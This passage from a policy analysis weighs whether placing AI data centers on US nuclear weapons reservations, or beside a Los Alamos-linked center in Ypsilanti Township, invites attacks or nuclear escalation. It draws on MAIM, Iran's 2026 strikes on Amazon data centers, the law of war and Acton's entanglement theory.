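On March 31 the board voted unanimously to oppose the center anywhere in the township. In its resolution, the board called the center a "Tier 1" high-value target for terrorists and foreign adversaries (Michigan Public, *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*, 2026). Bridge Michigan quoted a draft warning that the project would turn a civilian community into "a potential target zone". Township supervisor Brenda Stumbo argued that a facility with a Tier 1 classification belonged somewhere more secure (Meerschaert, *Ypsilanti Township to vote on resolution opposing Los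 Alamos facility*, 2026).

The university's president, Grasso (2026), and the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, said in July that no state or federal agency had rated the project a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk." They traced the phrase to the township's resolution and its attorney's letters, and said it did not mean there was a known threat. They were answering the local member of Congress, Dingell (2026), who had asked in June how the university and Los Alamos would protect residents given the project's "classification" at that level.

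They are right about the label, which is not evidence that a foreign government has the center on a target list. But the lack of an official rating doesn't show that the center is safe, and parts of the university's reassurance seem to conflict with its plans. In its public answers on security, the university says that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong at specialized federal sites, not on university campuses, yet its plans include a building for classified research. Grasso and Mason wrote in the same letter to Dingell that the computing could support Los Alamos's "core mission" of providing nuclear deterrence options for the military.

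The university's better argument is that the center will have no part in real-time operations during a conflict. Destroying it would not prevent any US missile launch. If an enemy can wait until the third day of a war to strike a warhead factory, it can wait even longer to strike a center that simulates aging warheads. The center would therefore rank low as a nuclear target, and the township's fear of sabotage or drones is more plausible than a fear of nuclear attack.

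Roe's question has had only a partial answer. Grasso and Mason said they preferred the township to the university's main campus in Ann Arbor because they needed land, water and a nearby high-voltage line. The university cites its faculty, its infrastructure and decades of joint research with Los Alamos as reasons to put the center in Michigan. Neither explanation compares the security of the Michigan site with that of Los Alamos or Savannah River.

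Oracle and OpenAI broke ground on a much larger AI data center in nearby Saline Township on June 1, 2026, according to 404 Media's *We Will Fight to Our Very Last Breath*. The engineer leading the university's project in Ypsilanti Township said it would be about a tenth the size, Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* reports. An attacker who wanted to slow American AI would choose the Saline Township center, though one who wanted to disrupt weapons research might choose the university's.

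The Energy Department's sites divide in a similar way. A rival attacking Portsmouth would be targeting the AI computing. At Savannah River, it could be targeting either the computing or the nuclear weapons work, and Washington would find it harder to tell which.

Moving the Los Alamos center to Savannah River, as Roe suggested, would remove a possible target from Ypsilanti Township and add it to a site that already has several. The move would do less to reduce escalation risk, because an attack on the center in Michigan would still be an attack on nuclear weapons research, although there would be no tritium or warhead parts nearby to hit by accident.

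The project is going ahead, but its weapons part is in doubt. The university's regents voted 7 to 1 on November 19, 2026, to approve $785 million in construction costs, and the township says it will sue (Samilton, 2026, *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*). The local water utility has refused to supply data centers for 12 months, and in August the township put a six-month hold on major electrical works. The university plans to start building in late 2027 and open the center in 2030 or 2031.

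The university lists $300 million from Los Alamos among the project's funds. But a Los Alamos spokesperson said the classified center was not in the NNSA's budget plans for future years and that each activity would need a separate agreement (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). So Ypsilanti Township could end up with a university computing center and no weapons research.

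### Attackers may be more careful near nuclear weapons

A government that wants to slow American AI has many data centers to choose from, and most are nowhere near a weapons plant. If it fears nuclear war, it has a strong reason to attack one of those instead of one at Savannah River. On this view, the weapons site partly protects the data center, which could be less likely to be attacked there than in a business park.

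CSIS makes a version of this argument about cyberattacks on the national laboratories. Hackers who break into an AI company's files usually face a limited response, partly because it is hard to prove who did it. If the same intrusion seemed to affect systems that support nuclear weapons, US officials could treat it as a serious provocation and retaliate with less restraint. CSIS reasons that adversaries would have to consider this risk beforehand, and that some might decide not to attack.

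The nuclear setting may make an attack less likely, but only because an attack there could set off a much more dangerous response. CSIS warns that these partnerships could deter some adversaries while "heightening escalation risks if an attack occurs". The net effect depends on how many attacks the setting prevents and how much more dangerous it makes the rest.

Caution may also lead attackers to choose weaker targets instead of giving up. CSIS expects hackers who can't get into a well-defended laboratory to go after its partners, and notes that a Chinese state-linked group has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts in this way. The physical equivalent for a data center would be a gas pipeline or a transmission line many miles outside the fence. Sabotage there would probably look less like an attack on nuclear weapons, so some of this shift might be welcome. But it would also be easier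 and less frightening to attempt, so a rival might try it more often.

The argument also assumes that the attacker thinks of the site as nuclear. It would almost certainly think of Savannah River that way. But at Portsmouth it might see a commercial data center on private land next to a closed uranium plant, and be no more cautious than it would be elsewhere. Officials in Washington might still consider the site nuclear.

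## Why might a rival attack the computers without starting a nuclear war?

Before the data center program, a rival had little to gain from attacking one of these sites unless it was ready to fight a nuclear war. If a conventional missile wrecked Savannah River's tritium buildings tomorrow, every US missile would still be ready to launch, and the warheads would weaken only over several years. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos paper, notes that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. The attacker would risk immediate war for a benefit it might not see until the 2030s.

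An attack on an AI data center could help the attacker much sooner. Training a new model there might take only months, so destroying the machines partway through could delay the model at a critical time. If the armed forces were using models that ran in the building, losing it could affect the fighting the same day. Generous and colleagues think that a lead of several months in AI could give a country a massive strategic advantage, and that fear of such a gap could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure.

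A rival could therefore attack the computers to stop the United States from building an AI system it fears or, during a war, to take away computing that US forces are using. The attacker would not want a nuclear war in either case.

### The argument for sabotaging a rival's AI

The best-known account of the preventive motive is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

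*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to invent weapons that leave other states defenseless. The paper's examples include technology that finds every missile submarine at sea, and missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. The second fear should be strong in Russia and China, whose security depends on being able to fire back. A government that expected to lose that ability might decide that sabotage now was less dangerous than waiting.

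*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that aims at dominance, so none of them tries. According to the paper, the leading AI powers are already in this position.

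Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's options as a ladder. The lowest step is espionage, to learn what the other side is building. Next comes covert sabotage, which spoils a training run so that the finished model performs poorly for no apparent reason. Above that are open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply, then physical strikes on them. The top step is a large-scale attack on many data centers, or threats against things unrelated to AI. They consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary" because they expect the quieter methods to work.

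As evidence that governments think this way, they note that US officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. But the United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the episode is also evidence of restraint. They also compare covert AI sabotage to Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant in peacetime. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Neither case involved an attack on a country with an arsenal like that of the United States.

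Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a desert compound. They argue that satellites could easily see it, missiles could reach it, and China would not sit idle while Americans finished it. Energy Secretary Wright has described the data center program as a way to accelerate "the next Manhattan Project". In practice, the department is doing something much more ordinary, leasing land to companies that will use part of their computing to serve paying customers. A Chinese planner might still take Wright at his word, particularly about Portsmouth, given OpenAI's plans there.

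### Does a weapons reservation count as remote?

Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large AI data centers in remote places, so that an attack on the computers would not endanger a city. They want to follow the example of the superpowers, which put missile silos and command posts far from big cities.

A missile aimed at a data center at Savannah River or Idaho National Laboratory would probably kill few people outside the site. Paducah and Portsmouth have much less land around them, but both are in rural areas.

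The same paper also recommends making each step on the ladder unmistakable, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for something worse. That makes a weapons reservation a poor site for the computers, because officials could mistake a strike on them for a strike on the arsenal.

A remote place with no nuclear history would meet both aims, and developers already favor the countryside for other reasons. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, reports that companies plan to build 67 percent of new US data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Keeping AI away from cities is therefore a good reason to choose a rural site, but that site doesn't need to be beside a tritium plant.

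### What the critics say

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a study of possible government strategies for advanced AI, threats of sabotage can deter a rival only if states define forbidden activities clearly and can monitor them. A state might, for example, forbid training any model that reaches a certain level of skill at hacking. But satellite images can't show how skilled a model is, and the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines they do show look much the same whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

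A rival would struggle to tell which kind of work was being done at Portsmouth or Paducah, since OpenAI plans to do both kinds at Portsmouth, and Paducah's users are still unnamed. The rival could easily think the most worrying work was at one site when it was at another.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and propose inspections. One idea, which they call speculative, is for an AI system to examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is following the rules, so that no secrets leak. Inspections would be especially awkward at Savannah River, where foreign visitors would be close to classified warhead work, although US and Russian inspectors did visit each other's missile bases under New START.

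A second criticism is that sabotage could slow AI for a time but not stop it. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, and that this progress doesn't depend on any one building. As companies learn to spread training over many places, they will eventually be able to advance without huge sites.

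Developers may take a while to spread training runs over distant sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Sevilla and Troynikov worked out how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but they expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Portsmouth's first computers are due in 2028. For at least the first few years, then, an attacker might still be able to delay an important model by hitting one campus.

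The most serious criticism is that relying on sabotage could still lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues count on spies and hackers to make missiles unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leading AI projects will probably become much harder to infiltrate, partly because AI systems will find and fix the projects' security flaws. If so, missiles could become the only threat left. In their hypothetical example, a government fires on a data center because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model there, and risks nuclear escalation.

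Guards at a weapons site could add to this problem. They may deter most attackers, but they would leave a government determined to stop a particular project there with fewer covert ways to do it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether. They think an unrestrained AI race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which danger is greater. They also observe that MAIM works only if the governments involved already believe in it. If China's leaders didn't expect AI to give anyone military dominance, they would have little reason to sabotage a US project. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think the two countries were in a real race yet, citing research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good public evidence that China was pursuing one. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so China's leaders may see more at stake now.

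MAIM is three Americans' argument about how rivals would reason, so it is weak evidence of what Russia or China would do. But its critics give little reason to think the data centers are safe. If states can't tell which sites meet the threshold for sabotage, a policy of sabotage is less likely to prevent a race and more likely to lead to an attack on the wrong building.

### How much one site would matter

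A rival might also gain little from an attack, because a 1-gigawatt data center like the one planned for Savannah River would be a small share of all US AI computing.

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including cooling and other equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If the same share applies to power, the United States had about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

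The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.4). If total power has grown at the same pace, the United States will end 2026 with about 40 gigawatts.

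| Total AI power capacity | Gigawatts | Share of a 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 30 | 3.3% |
| United States, end of 2025 | about 22 | 4.5% |
| United States, end of 2026 | about 40 | 2.5% |

At this rate the United States adds a gigawatt about every three weeks. The estimate is rough, but even if growth were half as fast, destroying the site would undo less than two months of it.

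One gigawatt is still large for a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in operation, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. These estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. A data center like Savannah River's would be among the four or so largest today, but it would no longer stand out by the end of 2028, when at least five others should each have more than 1.5 gigawatts.

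The data center OpenAI plans at Portsmouth would have more than three times the capacity of the largest project in the same ranking, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which is about 2.3 gigawatts. But only a tenth of Portsmouth's capacity is due in 2028, and by 2032, when OpenAI hopes to finish, the national total will be far higher than it is now.

A campus's share of national computing understates how much one company could lose with it. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing. A rival that feared OpenAI's next model would care about the campus's share of OpenAI's computing, which would be much larger. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected Stargate, the building program behind OpenAI's US data centers, to pass 9 gigawatts by 2029. A one-gigawatt campus would be about a ninth of that.

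Even so, OpenAI could keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and continue training on other machines, so one strike would only cause a delay. To hold back American AI as a whole, a rival would have to hit many sites, which is the top step of the MAIM ladder and close to general war. A rival therefore has a strong preventive reason to attack a single site only if it believes that a particular training run is about to produce something decisive. The critics point out that this is very hard to know from outside.

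### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

In a war, a country might attack data centers regardless of what it believes about superintelligence. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. This was the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

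Amazon said the drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting caused more damage (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that one can fail without the others. The attack knocked out two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. People in the country lost access to banking and food delivery apps.

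Iran attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in March and April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group, and an attack also damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. But most customers had restarted their work in other regions from backups or copies. Cheap drones had disabled expensive buildings for at least six months but had interrupted most of the work for much less time.

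Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. There is no public evidence that US or Israeli forces were using the three buildings. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defense think tank RUSI, Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew either way. They suggest that Iran also wanted to hurt American companies, frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. A state may therefore attack a data center mainly because of who owns it.

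Soon both sides were attacking data centers. On March 5, US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). The Intercept reports that on March 11 Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of dozens of technology sites in the region that it considered suitable targets, including data centers owned by Microsoft and Google.

The Revolutionary Guards later threatened 18 companies by name, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, as well as Boeing and the bank JP Morgan, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find people to assassinate. They said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1 they would answer every further assassination in Iran with an attack on one of the companies'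 facilities. The threat covered sites in the Middle East, not in the United States, according to Quartz. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran also threatened the $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE but did not attack it. That data center is part of the same OpenAI-led effort as the American Stargate sites.

Iran was already under attack when it did all this, and it struck buildings in nearby countries without nuclear weapons. A strike on Ohio or South Carolina would be a far bigger step. But the same motive applies to the American sites. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up their airstrikes on Iran, and the Portsmouth center may support national security research. In a war with the United States, a rival might well assume that the armed forces were relying on the country's largest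 AI campus.

A rival might also conclude from Ukraine's experience that hitting one building achieves little. When Russian missiles threatened Ukraine's command posts, the government moved intelligence and targeting data to the cloud and kept operating with little disruption, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*. US forces could do the same if they had planned for it and enough spare computing was available.

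### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of war, whether a data center is a lawful target depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. The usual test comes from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined it, but the Pentagon's law of war manual uses the same test. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action" and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Otherwise it is civilian, and nobody may target it.

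Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the lawyers Klonowska and Schmitt, applies this test to data centers. The building itself must serve military operations or be about to, so a contract between its owner and the armed forces is not enough. A data center qualifies if it processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI. It does not qualify merely because it trained a model that the armed forces later began using. But if it is still refining a model in military use, it could become a target, the Harvard law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept.

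An attacker that doubts whether a building is military must treat it as civilian, so it can't attack a data center to find out what happens inside. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked one for that purpose.

Most large data centers have many customers, which makes the rules harder to apply. On the prevailing view, one military use that meets the test makes the whole building a military objective. The attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, but lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel don't count civilian servers inside the building as a separate loss, while the Red Cross says attackers must count them. Backups elsewhere reduce the gain from destroying the building, but they don't legally protect it. Governments must do what they feasibly can to keep military computing apart from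 civilian services.

If OpenAI used Portsmouth only to train and run products for the public, the site would be civilian, whatever its history. If OpenAI also ran AI systems there for US forces in a war, an enemy could claim that at least the building housing them was a military objective. At Savannah River, the tritium plant would probably be a military objective in a major war, but a commercial data center ten miles away would not become one just because it was on the same reservation.

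The legal case for a preventive attack in peacetime is much weaker. The United Nations Charter bans the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and training an AI model in Ohio is hard to present as an armed attack. A government considering such an attack would therefore have a legal reason as well as a military one to choose sabotage it could deny.

### Who could reach the US interior

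Distance protects the American sites from most of the kinds of attack that hit the Gulf. The Modern War Institute judges that data centers inside large countries such as the United States and China have some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they can come from anywhere. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all have skilled state hackers, and US agencies repeatedly warned in 2026 that Iranian state hackers were targeting critical infrastructure. Cyber methods also leave less evidence of who was responsible, according to a study by University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories researchers, as described by Help Net Security. Any state that can recruit people in the country or send them there could also attempt sabotage, including with small drones, though probably on a limited scale.

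Far fewer states could carry out a conventional missile strike. Russia has bombers and submarines with conventional cruise missiles that could reach the US interior. China's ability to do the same is less certain, and Iran's missiles can't fly nearly that far. Russia, China and North Korea have ballistic missiles that could hit any of the five sites, but they built these to carry nuclear warheads. US commanders would almost certainly assume an incoming one was nuclear.

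A rival attacking preventively would most likely use cyberattack or sabotage, which would usually give US officials days or weeks to work out what had happened. A missile strike is more plausible during a war with Russia or China. Officials would then have minutes to judge it, while already watching for an attack on the arsenal.

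## Could an attack on the computers be taken for an attack on the nuclear arsenal?

Officials in Washington who saw a missile heading for Savannah River would know roughly where it was going before they knew what it carried or why someone had fired it. Since the Cold War, scholars have studied the mistakes that could follow, but mostly for attacks on missiles, submarines, radars and satellites. Much of their theory applies poorly to a warhead factory.

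### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Escalation is *inadvertent* when the side that caused it did not expect others to see its action as crossing a major line. The standard account is *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) by the political scientist Barry Posen, which studies the forces that faced each other in Europe in the 1980s. It argues that ordinary fighting between them on land, at sea and in the air could create pressure that turned a war nuclear, without a technical accident or a deliberate plan.

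In the classic example, NATO navies hunting the Soviet submarines that threatened their convoys would also have endangered the ones that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders losing missile submarines could not have been sure that NATO meant only to protect its shipping. Posen thought a country in this position might respond with anything from a single demonstration shot to a full attack on the other side's nuclear forces.

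Later writers use *entanglement* to mean that nuclear and non-nuclear assets are close enough, or overlap enough, that an attack on one can hit, threaten or seem aimed at the other. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017) applies the term to weapons that can carry nuclear or non-nuclear warheads, and to nuclear and non-nuclear forces that share bases or support. It also applies the term to non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and to *command and control*, meaning the sensors, communications and centers that leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear forces to act.

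A data center on a weapons reservation is entangled in the sense that it shares a site with nuclear work. But nearly all the examples in this literature are places with nuclear forces or command systems, whereas the nuclear work at Savannah River is manufacturing.

### Acton's three mechanisms

In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes three ways entanglement could lead to nuclear war: crisis instability, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) discusses examples of each.

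*Crisis instability* arises when a country fears that an enemy is about to destroy its nuclear forces. Russia's early-warning radars, for instance, also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb them in a conventional war to protect its own satellites. Russia could mistake the bombing for the start of an attack on its missiles. It might then disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the United States could see any of these moves as preparation for a nuclear strike. In the extreme case, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

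An attack on Savannah River would give the president no reason to fire weapons before losing them, because destroying the tritium buildings there would not disable any missiles or break the United States' links to its nuclear forces. Acton and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to worry about being disarmed for now, though that could change if those links became vulnerable.

*Misinterpreted warning* occurs when a country sees a non-nuclear attack on its warning or communications systems and wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is about to follow. This can happen even if the country doesn't fear being disarmed. For example, China might attack US early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past American defenses in the Pacific. Those satellites would also detect a nuclear attack on the United States, so officials in Washington might think China was disabling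 the satellites before launching one.

An attack on an enemy's early-warning systems could reasonably be taken as preparation for a nuclear strike, because a planner might well want to disable them just beforehand. A planner would be unlikely to bomb a tritium plant at that point, since doing so would put US forces on alert and leave their ability to retaliate untouched. An analyst who thought about what the plant does would therefore see little warning of a nuclear strike in an attack on it. Misinterpreted warning could still occur at Savannah River if an official knew only that a missile had hit a "nuclear weapons site", but that would be a cruder error than the one Acton describes.

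The *damage-limitation window* concerns plans, which the United States openly has, to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them all. To have any chance of success, such an operation would need excellent sensors and communications, for example to find mobile missile launchers. If a conventional attack began to destroy those systems, officials might fear that they had to act immediately or lose the option. Acton later added a preface saying he doesn't think such an operation would succeed against Russia or China. He argues that leaders in a large war might still be reluctant to give up the option.

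A data center, unlike a warhead factory, might help find mobile missiles, because the job requires searching huge amounts of satellite and radar data, and AI is well suited to that. If US commanders ran that work at Portsmouth, the computers would be part of the system whose loss Acton worries about, even though the uranium plant next door is closed. The same would be true if the computers were in a suburb of Dallas. No announced plan for any of the five sites includes such work, although the Portsmouth center could have dedicated support for national security research.

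*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes on command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces that are meant only to win a conventional war but also weaken the target's control of its nuclear forces. An enemy could do this by bombing a data center to disrupt airstrike planning, without knowing that the same computers also helped to track missiles. In Acton's theory, the military's use of the data center therefore matters more than past nuclear weapons production nearby.

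### Losing a factory creates no rush

In each of Acton's mechanisms, a government believes that if it waits, it could permanently lose something, such as its missiles, its warning of an attack or its chance to limit the damage. The main reason to doubt that the theory applies to production sites is that after an attack on a warhead factory, a government can wait a week and still have every option it had on the first day.

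Some strategists doubt the theory even where it fits best. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that entanglement writers rarely explain why a leader would choose to start a nuclear war, and mostly rely on the idea that a country will use its weapons if it expects to lose them. Kroenig and Massa think this is a false dilemma, because leaders nearly always have other choices. They point out that countries used, and threatened to use, weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles throughout the Cold War, in the 1991 Gulf War and in the rivalry between India and Pakistan, without this leading to nuclear use.

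If they are right about attacks on missiles and radars, an attack on a factory should be even less dangerous. But their evidence is thin. In *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Acton considers a similar argument about American cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, which the United States has fired several times at targets near Russia without starting a nuclear war. He notes that the United States was not at war with Russia on any of those occasions, so they provide little evidence of how Moscow would react to missiles aimed at Russia itself. He thinks there is almost no evidence for either side.

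Kroenig and Massa's criticism is also strongest against the final step, a leader's order to launch a nuclear strike, and weaker against earlier steps such as alerts, threats and attacks on the enemy's launchers. Governments have taken steps like these on bad information. During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, US officials wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) says this belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one.

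An attack on a weapons site could therefore contribute to a nuclear war even if it gave no one an immediate reason to start one. It would have to provoke a response that threatened something more urgent to protect than a factory. This could plausibly happen in two ways, one beginning with a theft of AI secrets and the other with a missile attack.

### A theft that looks like reconnaissance

A hacker who breaks into an AI company usually wants to copy files rather than damage them. The most valuable files are the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it.

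CSIS explains how a theft of this kind could look like an attack on nuclear weapons. Classified weapons systems run on networks with no outside connection. But the national laboratories also have less restricted networks, where researchers prepare data, run scientific models and share files with partners. When an AI company works with a laboratory, its models may end up in the same places as information related to nuclear work. An intruder looking for the models' weights could appear to be gathering intelligence on the weapons program.

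The defenders would struggle to tell preparation for an attack from spying, because hackers usually have to break into a network and explore it before attacking, and spies do the same. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, notes that network operators often have this problem. A government that found an intruder during a crisis might expect serious damage and decide to strike first, with its own hackers or even conventional weapons.

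Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, gives two reasons why studying the malicious software more closely may not settle the question. Working out what the software can do takes time, perhaps more than leaders have in a fast-moving crisis. And even if it can only spy, the intruder could use the same security hole to install something more destructive until the defenders find and close the hole.

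Acton describes two other errors that could make an intrusion seem worse than it was. Malicious software may spread from its intended target to a more sensitive system, and the defender may blame the wrong country. Both could happen where an AI company and a weapons laboratory share a network. But Acton limits his argument to nuclear forces and their command systems, and judges other cyber risks less serious. His argument clearly doesn't cover the computers that schedule maintenance at a tritium plant.

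CSIS's argument is about work that companies and laboratories do together, wherever they are located. A company in California, for example, can have a direct connection to Los Alamos. If the tenant at Savannah River kept its network separate from the government's, a theft of its models should look much like a theft anywhere else, even though they share a site. OpenAI's work with Los Alamos could create the problem CSIS describes even at Portsmouth if the company used the same systems for both.

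The most worrying link may be elsewhere in the complex, at Sandia, where CSIS reports that researchers are developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. An intruder who reached that work while looking for commercial secrets would be close to the systems that Acton does worry about.

Suppose that a data center is running at Savannah River and that China and the United States are close to war over Taiwan. Chinese hackers steal a contractor's password so they can copy an AI model. The contractor also does repairs for the tritium plant, and the password opens an unclassified server that holds the repair schedule. The hackers look through the server and leave. Two days later, the plant's security staff find that someone has been there.

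Staff at a nuclear weapons site report an intrusion during a crisis. For the first day or so, nobody knows who did it. Intelligence analysts then tell the president that it was probably China, which might have been trying to steal AI models or learn how to stop tritium work. The plant can disconnect the server and keep working, and even a month-long closure would not affect the arsenal. The president has time to ask for more evidence or contact Beijing.

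The danger would increase if the president decided to retaliate. American hackers might attack a Chinese military network that controls conventional missiles. If China's nuclear missiles used parts of the same network, Beijing might fear that it was losing control of its deterrent, which is crisis instability in Acton's sense. Acton and colleagues report that China seems particularly worried about such cyberattacks.

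At that point, a nuclear war would still require several more bad decisions, each of which takes time. The scenario also depends on the shared password, without which the theft would be a commercial crime that took place at a nuclear weapons site.

CSIS expects the more serious consequences of being caught near nuclear systems to discourage some intruders, but they can deter only hackers who know they are near such systems. In the Savannah River example, the hackers thought they were using an AI contractor's password and found the repair schedule only after they got in.

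CSIS cites no case in which US officials mistook commercial spying for reconnaissance of nuclear systems. The argument is plausible, but it remains untested.

### A missile heading for Savannah River

A missile would give officials much less time. They might also be unsure whether it was nuclear or conventional, because Russia, China and the United States all have aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, or nuclear and conventional weapons that look alike. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and the opposite mistake a false negative.

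US officials made both mistakes during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba had nuclear weapons, and they mistook nuclear-armed Soviet cruise missiles for conventional ones. Acton finds that leaders who are unsure tend to assume the worst.

Acton is nevertheless more worried about the period before anyone fires. Once a missile is in flight, the target country has only minutes to choose, largely between doing nothing and launching a nuclear response. He thinks that response is unlikely, partly because it is hard to organize in time. Before launch, the uncertainty can last for weeks, and a government can choose from many smaller steps. Each is more likely than a nuclear response, and each could make the crisis worse.

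There is an old argument about how risky it is when a country can't tell whether incoming missiles carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Optimists hold that a country whose forces can survive a small attack has no reason to respond before the missiles land. Pessimists reply that it might expect a much larger attack to follow, and that even a small chance of nuclear war is too much. If the missiles were headed for a data center at a weapons site, the country would also have to guess whether the target was the computers or the arsenal.

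In a hypothetical war between Russia and the United States over the Baltic states, neither side has used nuclear weapons. US forces in Europe rely on AI models that run at Savannah River. A Russian submarine in the Atlantic fires four conventional cruise missiles at the data center there. Russian attack submarines also carry nuclear cruise missiles, so the United States could not tell from the type of vessel whether the warheads were nuclear.

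The missiles fly low, so American radars may not find them until they are near the coast. Savannah River is about 90 miles inland, and a missile flying at 550 miles an hour would get there in roughly ten minutes. At first, the missiles could be heading for Kings Bay, the Georgia base of the Atlantic fleet's nuclear missile submarines, about 170 miles south of the site, or for the Army's cyber headquarters at Fort Gordon, about 30 miles from it. The site becomes the most likely target only in the last few minutes, and even then nobody can tell whether the missiles will hit the tritium buildings, the pit factory or the computers.

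The president does not have to decide anything before the four cruise missiles hit the factory. In *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Acton considers a Chinese missile in flight whose warhead is unknown. He argues that because the US arsenal is so hard to destroy, Washington would have little reason to use nuclear weapons before the warhead exploded and its type became clear. The same reasoning applies to the cruise missiles. Within minutes of impact, people at the site and satellites that watch for nuclear explosions would confirm that the warheads were conventional.

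The hours after that would be more dangerous, because officials would have to decide what Russia had intended. If all four missiles hit the data center, its intent would be fairly clear. If one went astray and hit the tritium buildings, some officials would argue that Russia had begun to attack the nuclear weapons complex. Acton and colleagues warn that leaders who had thought inadvertent escalation unlikely in peacetime would be more inclined to assume the worst about ambiguous events.

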